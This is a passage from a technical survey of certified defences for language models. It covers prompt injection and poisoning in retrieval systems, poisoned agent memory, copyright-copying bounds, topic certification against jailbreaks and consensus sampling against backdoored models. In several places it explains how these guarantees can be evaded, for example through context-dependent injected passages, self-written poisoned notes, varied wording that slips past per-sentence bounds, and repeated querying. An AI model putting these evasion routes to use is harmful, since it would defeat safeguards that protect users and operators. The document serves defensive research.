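With a budget of 0.01, a 100-token answer has a total of 1, and the limit for the one-in-a-million outcome is √(2.718 × 10⁻⁶), or 0.165%. With a budget of 1.0, the total reaches 10 after ten tokens, and the limit is 14.8%. The limit reaches 100% when the total equals the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. A budget of 1.0 therefore gives no guarantee for answers longer than 13 tokens, a budget of 5 gives none beyond two tokens, and a budget of 10 gives none beyond one. Even with a budget of 0.01, the limit rises to 9%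 for a 900-token answer, the maximum length in the main paraphrasing experiments.

The bound is loose when the total is small. An exact calculation for a single event at order 2 gives a limit of

Q(E) + √(Q(E) · (1 − Q(E)) · (e^D − 1)),

which lowers 0.165% to 0.131% and makes almost no difference to 14.8%. The growth with length is not just a weakness of the proof, as the attack on every position shows. A longer answer gives the attacker more chances.

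Random batches slow the growth of privacy loss in DP training. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) points out that a retrieval system lacks this benefit because it deliberately picks the most relevant passages. Reported budgets can hide this problem. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy accounting in RAG, finds that the same nominal ε of 10 can be a limit on one response, a cap on all uses of one document, or a one-time privacy loss. A per-token budget covers an even smaller unit and means little until it is multiplied by the length of the answer.

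To use the guarantee, an operator must also know how likely the bad outcome is without the passage. For one exact sentence, the operator can calculate this from the model's own probabilities. For a broad category, such as all answers that recommend a certain product, the operator has to estimate it by sampling, and it takes about three million runs without a bad outcome to establish a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. Many harmful outcomes are more common than that. At a budget of 0.01 over 100 tokens, the probability of an outcome could rise from 1% to about 14%.

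### When the passage holds the answer

The method keeps the answer close to the one the model would give without the passage, so it helps only if that answer is sound. If the question itself contains an injection, or another poisoned passage remains in the prompt, the method keeps the answer close to a bad one. A poisoned passage can also push a legitimate passage out of the search results, and removing the poisoned one afterwards doesn't restore the legitimate one.

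In the injection test, the researchers marked only the passage they had poisoned and left all the others in place, so the run without the marked passage was as good as it could be. An operator who knew which passage was poisoned would delete it, but in practice the operator knows only where each passage came from and may have to mark everything from the open web.

Limiting the influence of untrusted text also limits how much useful facts can change the answer, because the method does not distinguish them from hidden instructions. Both make the model likely to write something it would not have written otherwise. If the correct answer is an obscure name with a probability of one in a million without the passage, a budget of 1.0 lets an honest passage raise that probability to at most 0.13%, the same limit that applies to an equally unlikely phrase from an attacker.

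Thareja and colleagues measured this loss in one of their privacy experiments. They took 100 excerpts from court cases, marked the names, dates and other personal details, and had the model paraphrase each excerpt. Then they asked multiple-choice questions about specific details, each with four options:

| Text used to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original excerpt | 98% |
| Excerpt with the marked details removed | 34% |
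| Paraphrase with a budget of 0.01 | 37% |
| Paraphrase with a budget of 0.1 | 38% |
| Paraphrase with a budget of 5 | 60% |
| Paraphrase with a budget of 10 | 85% |

At the budgets that preserve much of the information, the proof stops providing a useful guarantee within two tokens. A budget of 5 looks like a reasonable compromise in the two experiments, with 60% accuracy and 0.2% of injections succeeding, but only the measurements show that it protects the answer. The two experiments also used different tasks, so nobody has yet measured accuracy and resistance to injection on the same questions.

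The method therefore works well when the model could mostly answer without the passages, and they add background or affect the style. It is a poor fit for search, because people search for facts that the model can't supply without the retrieved text.

Thareja and colleagues also describe a version with several marked groups, which makes one mixture for each group and averages them. If ten passages are each marked separately, a single poisoned one controls only a tenth of the average, and a budget of 1.0 per token limits its effect to a divergence of about 0.16. But each honest passage has to stay within the same budget. Even if all ten contain the obscure name, each mixture gives it a probability of 0.13%, and their agreement doesn't raise the average above that.

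### Voting among separate passages

When several sources are available, their agreement is good evidence that an answer is right. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this agreement to obtain certificates without limiting what any one passage can contribute to its own answer. Its system, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. An injection can take over the answer from its own passage, but the model never reads that passage alongside the others.

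For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote across passages, just as DPA, the voting defence against poisoned training data, takes a vote across partitions. If an attacker inserts one of the ten passages in a list, that passage cannot change the result as long as the leading answer among the nine honest passages is more than one vote ahead.

Free text is harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different votes. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then answers the question using only those keywords. One poisoned passage can raise any keyword's count by at most one, so the attacker can affect only whether keywords just below the threshold are kept. To certify an answer, a program tries every combination of these borderline keywords and checks the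 worst result. It cannot certify the answer if there are more than 15 of them.

Another version adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages. A poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so a token that leads by more than 1 cannot lose its lead. If the lead is small, the system can use the token the model would choose without any passages, which the attacker cannot affect.

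Xiang and colleagues tested the system with one poisoned passage in ten. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, Mistral-7B was right 81% of the time without an attack, and for 71% of questions no poisoned passage could make it wrong. On short-answer questions of this kind, keyword voting was right 71% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG, but only 38% of questions had a certificate. The quality score for biographies fell more, from 78 out of 100 to 63 in the most robust version, with a guaranteed score of 51. Answering took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as with ordinary RAG.

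Measured robustness was again much better than the guarantee. Under prompt injection, Mistral-7B with keyword voting answered 72% of the short news questions correctly, compared with 5% for ordinary RAG.

These certificates measure a system in advance, because computing them requires the honest passages and the correct answer, and an operator has neither when a real question arrives. They also require the useful honest passages to outnumber the poisoned ones, so certified accuracy is zero when five of ten passages are poisoned. Questions that require facts from two pages are a problem even without an attacker, because no single passage can answer them. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones.

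*RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024) reaches a similar condition for privacy. Its method works when enough documents cover the question that no single person's document affects the response. Both privacy and robustness to a poisoned passage are therefore easier to achieve for widely reported facts than for facts with a single source.

### Choosing passages before the model reads them together

Reading passages separately loses information, so later systems try to remove the poisoned ones and then let the model read the rest together. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the model first answers from each passage alone. A separate classifier marks which pairs of answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set of passages with no contradictions, preferring passages the search engine ranked higher. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, biographies written this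 way scored 80, compared with 61 for keyword voting. With an injection in the top-ranked passage, the scores were 78 and 60.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. The theorem applies when at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned, the list is long enough, and the classifier rarely makes mistakes. With eight honest passages, the classifier must wrongly report a contradiction between two of them less than 6.25% of the time. The classifier that Shen and colleagues used is wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test and 30% of the time on a deliberately difficult one. These are overall error rates, so they don't show directly that the condition fails, but they give little reason to assume it holds.

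The theorem also assumes that the model will give a contradictory answer when it reads a poisoned passage alone. An attacker could write a passage that leads to an ordinary answer when read alone but contains an instruction that applies only when other passages are present. Once the filter lets this passage through, nothing limits its effect on the final answer.

Two systems compare numerical representations of the passages instead. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, prove that their filter removes every poisoned passage if the poisoned passages are a minority and their representations are far enough from those of the honest ones. They state that a false passage need not meet this condition. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, prove a limit on how far poisoned passages can move the combined representation that the model receives. A small move could still change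 the answer, and their defence mainly targets false information rather than prompt injection. Neither proof covers passages with arbitrary content.

### Poisoned agent memory

The problem lasts longer when an AI agent keeps notes between sessions, because someone who talks to the agent today can plant a false note that it retrieves for another user next month. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combines two defences. The system signs each note with a secret key when the agent writes it and ignores unsigned notes, which stops an attacker who breaks into the database but doesn't have the key. A legitimate user can still get a false note signed by talking to the agent, so the second defence uses random selection.

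For each question, the system retrieves 20 notes, draws five of them at random, and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. Another language model judges whether each answer is correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common verdict.

This is the masking method from text classification, applied to notes instead of words. If one of the 20 notes is false, it has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of appearing in a given draw. In the worst case, every draw with a false note gives a malicious answer. The chance that this happens in at least three of the five draws is 10.4% with one false note, 40% with two and 68% with three. In 450 trials with one false note, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 93% in a smaller test without the defence. The defence reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

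The 10.4% limit assumes that ties are broken against the malicious answer. The system returns the most common of three verdicts, so two malicious verdicts can tie with two correct ones if the fifth is "neither". If every such tie went to the attacker, the limit would be 37%.

The 10.4% is a chance of failure, unlike the δ in PixelDP, and it applies to every question. If 20 users ask questions that retrieve the false note, the chance that at least one gets a malicious answer could be as high as 89%. Most of this risk comes from using only five draws. With 33 draws, the 10.4% limit would fall below 0.1%, the usual standard for images, but each draw takes one call to the agent's model and one to the judge.

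The judge is a more basic problem. If it could reliably recognise malicious answers, the system could just refuse to return them and would not need a vote. If it makes mistakes that an attacker can exploit, the proof fails. Sharma introduced the judge because counting identical answers failed badly. The malicious answers all repeated the same false figure while the honest ones varied in wording, so in one test the attacker won 93% of the votes despite usually being in the minority. RobustRAG's keyword counts handle varied wording without relying on a model to identify malicious answers, so they are a better basis for a proof.

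Sharma also tested an attack in which the agent itself wrote the false note after an ordinary conversation. The note reached the retrieved set every time, with a valid signature. The signature proved that the agent had written the note, but not where the information came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes several ways untrusted text can lose its label like this, including through the agent's own summaries and through trusted tools that repeat what they receive. DP-Fusion has the same weakness because its guarantee covers only text that somebody has marked.

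Louck's remedy ties each note's authority to its original source, so a summary of an untrusted page remains untrusted. It aims to control which notes can trigger a payment, a change of settings or a release of data, with machine-checked guarantees. This protects the agent's actions without requiring a limit on how much a passage can change an answer's wording.

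## Bounding what a language model says by a reference model

DP-Fusion limits the effect of one marked passage and assumes that the rest of the prompt is harmless. When the user is the attacker, the whole prompt is untrusted, so there is no harmless part to compare with. A developer can instead compare the deployed model with a reference model that lacks the knowledge needed for a bad answer or never receives the prompt. If no answer is much more likely from the deployed model than from the reference model, then answers the reference almost never produces are also rare from the deployed model. This guarantee holds for every prompt an attacker could write, not just those within a certified radius.

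### Near access-freeness

The idea comes from copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to let developers train on protected works while limiting the chance that the model reproduces one. For each protected work C, they compare the model p with a model safe_C, trained without C. The model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

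D_∞(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k.

D_∞ is the Rényi divergence of order infinity. Logarithms in this section are to base 2, so k is a number of bits. Every answer is then at most 2^k times as likely under p as under safe_C. Adding this up over all the answers in a set E gives

p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E|x).

For copyright, E is the set of texts substantially similar to C. A model that never saw a novel is extremely unlikely to write a page of it. If it gives each of the page's 200 tokens a probability of 10%, the exact page has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, and even k = 100 raises that only to about 10⁻¹⁷⁰.

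The inequality resembles one half of pure DP, but it limits the model's answers, not the trained model itself. A model whose weights stored the whole training set would violate DP, but it could still be near access-free if it never reproduced the stored works in its answers.

Vyas and colleagues achieve this without adding noise. They split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined system gives each answer a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. A memorised text has a high probability under only one model, so taking the minimum nearly removes it. If each model outputs its own memorised work half the time and the two otherwise behave identically, the minimum keeps only the shared half. Rescaling then doubles every remaining probability, so k is 1 bit.

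Computing this minimum for every possible answer is impractical for large models. An alternative, CP-k, draws an answer from any model, such as one trained on all the data, and rejects it if that model gives it more than 2^k times the probability that at least one of the two half-data models does. Rejecting some answers makes the accepted ones more likely, which adds a little to the final divergence.

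To test CP-k, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two images to CIFAR-10, so that the copies made up about 2% of the training data. With a threshold of 500 bits, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the generated images, and none of the 2,000 images sampled from the filtered model was a copy. A typical CIFAR-10 image contains about 7,700 bits of information, so they estimate that even with this threshold, the probability of generating an exact copy would be far below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. The estimate does not cover images that are merely similar.

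### Copying that the definition allows

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can still reproduce protected works word for word. In one example, a system takes the minimum of two models' probabilities for each text and rescales the results, so k depends on the prompt. Suppose one model always recites a particular poem when the prompt describes its theme, while the other never saw the poem and would write it with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. The poem is then the only text that both models could produce, so rescaling gives it a probability of 1. The theorem still holds, but k for this prompt is 199 bits, which is just large enough to allow the copy. The user supplied only the poem's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

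Another example works even when k is fixed for all prompts. Each answer can reveal up to k bits of the training data, so a user can recover a whole work by asking many questions. With k = 1, the bound allows a model to answer every yes-or-no question about a stored text correctly, because a reference model that guesses at random is right half the time.

Experiments provide some evidence of the same weakness. Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi attacked a protected image generator by querying it repeatedly and keeping the closest match to a chosen work. According to Aloni Cohen, this raised the chance of a copy from 0.40% to 13.64% with the work's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with optimised prompts. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi tested a variant of CP-k that accepts a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so the original theorem does not directly apply.

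Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann object that the law does not excuse someone for copying a work because they would otherwise have copied the same text from somewhere else. Aloni Cohen agrees, and concludes that the definition can help only by making similar outputs unlikely.

Vyas and colleagues claimed less than some of this criticism suggests. They state that their method cannot rule out infringement in all settings. They also accept that a model may reproduce a work if the user pastes it into the prompt and asks for it back, since a model trained without the work would do the same.

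Aloni Cohen grants that near access-freeness may be useful in practice, but he proposes a stronger definition that covers everything a user does with the model. DP training satisfies it if each protected work influences at most one training example. With δ = 0, the user's chance of copying is at most about e^ε · N · β. N is the number of protected works behind the training data, and β is the user's chance of copying a given work when the model never had access to it. At ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs a β below about three in a billion. (The paper's own illustration gives one in a million, which does not follow from its formula.)

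### A guide model that never reads the prompt

If the reference model takes the prompt as input, an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a reference model that never receives the prompt. Its method, VALID, is for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a health service's chatbot that should not explain how to commit tax fraud.

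VALID combines a capable language model L with a small guide model G, trained from scratch only on text about the permitted topic. It handles a prompt x as follows:

1. Draw an answer y from L and count its tokens, N.
2. Compute L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer, and G(y), the probability that the guide would write it with no prompt at all.
3. Return y if log(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN.
4. Otherwise try again, and decline to answer after T failed attempts.

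If M is the whole system, then for every prompt x and every answer y,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

To prove this, fix x and y. If L(y|x) is greater than 2^(kN) · G(y), the third step always rejects y, so the system never returns it. Otherwise, each attempt draws y with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). The system makes at most T attempts, so it returns y with probability at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound does not depend on x, so it holds for any prompt, even one written by an attacker with full access to both models.

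An attacker's best prompt raises the probability of the forbidden answer exactly to the limit, because an answer that becomes too likely under L fails the test. Most other attacks try to make the forbidden answer as likely as possible.

Suppose the forbidden answer is a 20-token sentence about tax fraud, and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01. Then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰. With k = 3 and one attempt, 2^(kN) is 2⁶⁰, or 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and the bound is 1.15 × 10⁻²². Each token contributes a factor of 0.01 × 2³, or 0.08. The bound is useful only if the geometric mean of the guide's token probabilities is below 2⁻ᵏ, which is one in eight here. The bound is also much weaker for short answers. A three-token answer with the same token probabilities has a bound of 0.05%.

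The threshold has to grow with the length of the answer because even a good answer becomes less likely under the guide, G, relative to L as it gets longer. Emde and colleagues give the example of an acceptable answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 under L and 0.05 under G. The ratio of the answer's probabilities doubles with every token, so a fixed allowance of 10 bits would reject every such answer longer than ten tokens. Some gap is unavoidable because only L receives the question as input.

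### Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three topics. For Shakespeare's plays and computing news, L was a fine-tuned Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. For medical questions, it was Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The guides had between 34 and 184 million parameters. The forbidden test texts included film reviews, an old Bible translation and, for the medical system, answers to general-knowledge questions.

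With k set so that the system rejected 10% of legitimate answers, 95% of the forbidden texts in each of the three tests had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For the median forbidden text in the medical test, the bound was 24 orders of magnitude below the probability L assigned to the text after an ordinary prompt. This comparison understates the benefit, because an attack could make the text much more likely under L.

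The results varied more when L wrote the off-topic answers itself. At the same 10% rejection rate, the median bound was 33 orders of magnitude below L's probability. But for a tenth of the answers, the bound was at least eight orders of magnitude above that probability, so the certificate added nothing for those answers. The system had to reject about 20% of legitimate answers before the bound was lower than L's probability for at least nine tenths of the off-topic answers.

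VALID separated medical from forbidden texts best at k = 5.35, where it rejected 99% of the forbidden texts and 1% of the medical ones. But this higher k loosens the bound, which rises from about 10⁻²² to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the 20-token sentence above.

A stricter certificate also makes the system less useful, as the results on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, show:

| Largest bound for any forbidden test answer | Score on PubMedQA |
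|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

A question counts as correct if L chooses the right option and VALID separately accepts the long answer supplied with the dataset, so these scores do not directly measure the answers users would receive.

Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the rate of false rejections at most settings of k, and loosened the bound by only a factor of five.

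### When forbidden sentences are countless

The chance of receiving some forbidden answer can be far higher than the bound of 10⁻²² on one sentence, because there are an enormous number of ways to word the same harmful advice. Suppose each of the 20 positions in the example has several interchangeable tokens, each with a guide probability of 0.01. The table gives the sum of the bounds for all the resulting sentences.

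| Choices at each position | Number of sentences | Limit on their total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.15 × 10⁻²² |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1.2% |
| 13 | 1.9 × 10²² | none |

An attacker could exploit this by prompting L to vary its wording at random. Each wording is then unlikely enough to pass the test, even if almost every answer contains the harmful advice.

The total probability of a set F of N-token answers is at most 2^(kN) · T · G(F), where G(F) is the probability that the guide produces an answer in F. To keep this bound below one in a million in the example, G(F) must be below about 10⁻²⁴, which is too low to establish by sampling from the guide.

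Emde and colleagues cannot list every forbidden sentence, so they define their domain certificate as the largest bound on any single forbidden answer and, in practice, compute it from a finite test set. But one of their examples treats it as a limit on the whole set of forbidden answers. They suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year needs a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so this is roughly right for one particular sentence. If the set contains 1,000 sentences, each with that bound, the certificate allows about 315 forbidden answers a year.

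*BEAVER* (2025) describes a method that bounds the total chance of a risky answer, but for only one prompt at a time. To draw conclusions about many prompts, it tests a random sample of 300 for each task. On a test of secure programming, at least 27% of the prompts were risky for each model. Such results cover whole sets of answers but not prompts that an attacker designs. VALID covers every prompt, but only one answer at a time.

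### Finding a reference that is both safe and useful

VALID's guide has to give every forbidden answer a low probability, while giving good answers a probability within k bits per token of the capable model's. A guide trained only on medical text can probably do this when the forbidden answers are about tax fraud. It would do much worse at separating safe medical advice from dangerous advice, because both use the same vocabulary. Emde and colleagues say a guide may not be able to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They present VALID as a way to keep a model on topic, not to align it with human values.

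The guide also scores the answer without the question. It therefore gives "Once a year" the same score whether the user asked how often a tax return is due or how often to shower, though the reply is reasonable only for the first question. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the subject can be identified from the answer alone.

A larger guide helps only up to a point. In the medical tests, a guide with 27 million parameters gave clearly weaker certificates than one with 60 million, but increasing the size to 184 million had mixed results. There may not be enough text on a narrow topic to train a large guide well. For a general-purpose assistant, a guide broad enough to cover all its legitimate answers would probably have learned much of the forbidden material too.

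For copyright, the reference can be more capable, because a developer can train it on a broad collection of suitably licensed text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) trains a reference with 1.8 billion parameters on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text. At each token, the method blends the reference's prediction with that of a stronger model and limits how far the result may move from the reference. Both models read the prompt. Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the difference in measured copying between the strong model and the reference. With Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model, generation took about 1.1 times as long.

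The guarantee is weaker than near access-freeness at order infinity, because the main version limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average. If this divergence is at most K bits, an event with probability Q under the reference has probability at most (K + 1)/log(1/Q) under the blended model. Suppose the reference would write each token of a certain 100-token passage with probability 10%, so that log(1/Q) is 332. With K = 100, the blended model could copy the passage up to about 30% of the time. The same limit at order infinity would keep the probability below about 10⁻⁶⁹. He and colleagues also describe a version for order infinity.

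Their algorithm enforces its limit as it generates each answer, which can prevent more copying than the average guarantee requires. But it also carries unused allowance forward. With an allowance of one bit per token, if the two models agree exactly on the first 232 tokens of an answer, enough allowance would build up to copy the next 100 tokens with certainty. He and colleagues reduce the starting allowance when the prompt looks memorised, but more can still build up during a long answer.

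*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) describes a method that needs no fully licensed reference model. It combines two models trained on separate data and keeps the text written so far about equally likely under both. The method reproduced substantially less memorised text than the original method of Vyas and colleagues. But it relies on each protected work appearing in no more than one of the two training sets, which is difficult to ensure when other documents quote or adapt the work.

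### Consensus among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, remove the need to know which reference is safe. An operator has n models and assumes that at least s of them are safe on the prompt in question. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer y, and computes the probability of y under all n models. It returns y with probability

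(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all n probabilities).

If it rejects y, it starts again, and after R rounds it declines to answer. An answer that only one model would give is therefore unlikely to pass.

The chance that the system gives a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In each round, the algorithm draws an answer y with probability equal to the average of the probabilities that the n models assign to y. Multiplying this by the probability of accepting y gives the average of the s lowest of those probabilities, which cannot exceed the average over any group of s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful answers bounds the chance of a harmful answer in one round by the average chance for the s safest models, and running R rounds multiplies this bound by at most R.

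This limit covers a whole set of answers, even if nobody can list or recognise them, and the factor R does not itself grow with the length of an answer. It can therefore cover harms that inspection cannot reliably find, such as a hidden message in an image or a deliberate flaw in a long program. An untrusted model can influence each answer by at most log(R + 1) bits, but leakage can still add up over repeated use. With R = 4 the limit is 2.3 bits per answer, so leaking a 67-bit secret would take at least 29 answers.

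The system answers often only if the safe models give similar probabilities to the same answers. Their overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability any safe model gives each one. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the probability that the system declines to answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Keeping this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the limit on harm by 44.

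Long answers are a serious problem because the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. If the overlap is one in a million, a hostile third model can make the system need about 1.4 million rounds for a 50% chance of answering. The guarantee then limits the system's risk only to 1.4 million times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues expect much more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and for tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

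Consensus sampling was tested on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It declined to return any image 37% of the time with one round and never with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The hostile source was also simple to detect, since it gave its own image a probability of 1.

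*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor that always answers and excludes models it identifies as unsafe. Always answering increases the risk when the models disagree. Kalai and colleagues prove that, without further information about which models are safe, the multiplier on risk for any method that never declines is at least 1/Z, where Z is the chance that one round of consensus sampling returns an answer. In the example with an overlap of one in a million, that multiplier could be two million. A successor can get below this bound only if it identifies the unsafe models correctly.

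The models in consensus sampling all read the prompt, unlike VALID's guide. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks work on many models at once, so even the safest models are likely to comply and the limit on harm is high. A backdoor planted in one model does not affect the others, so an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than n − s of them.
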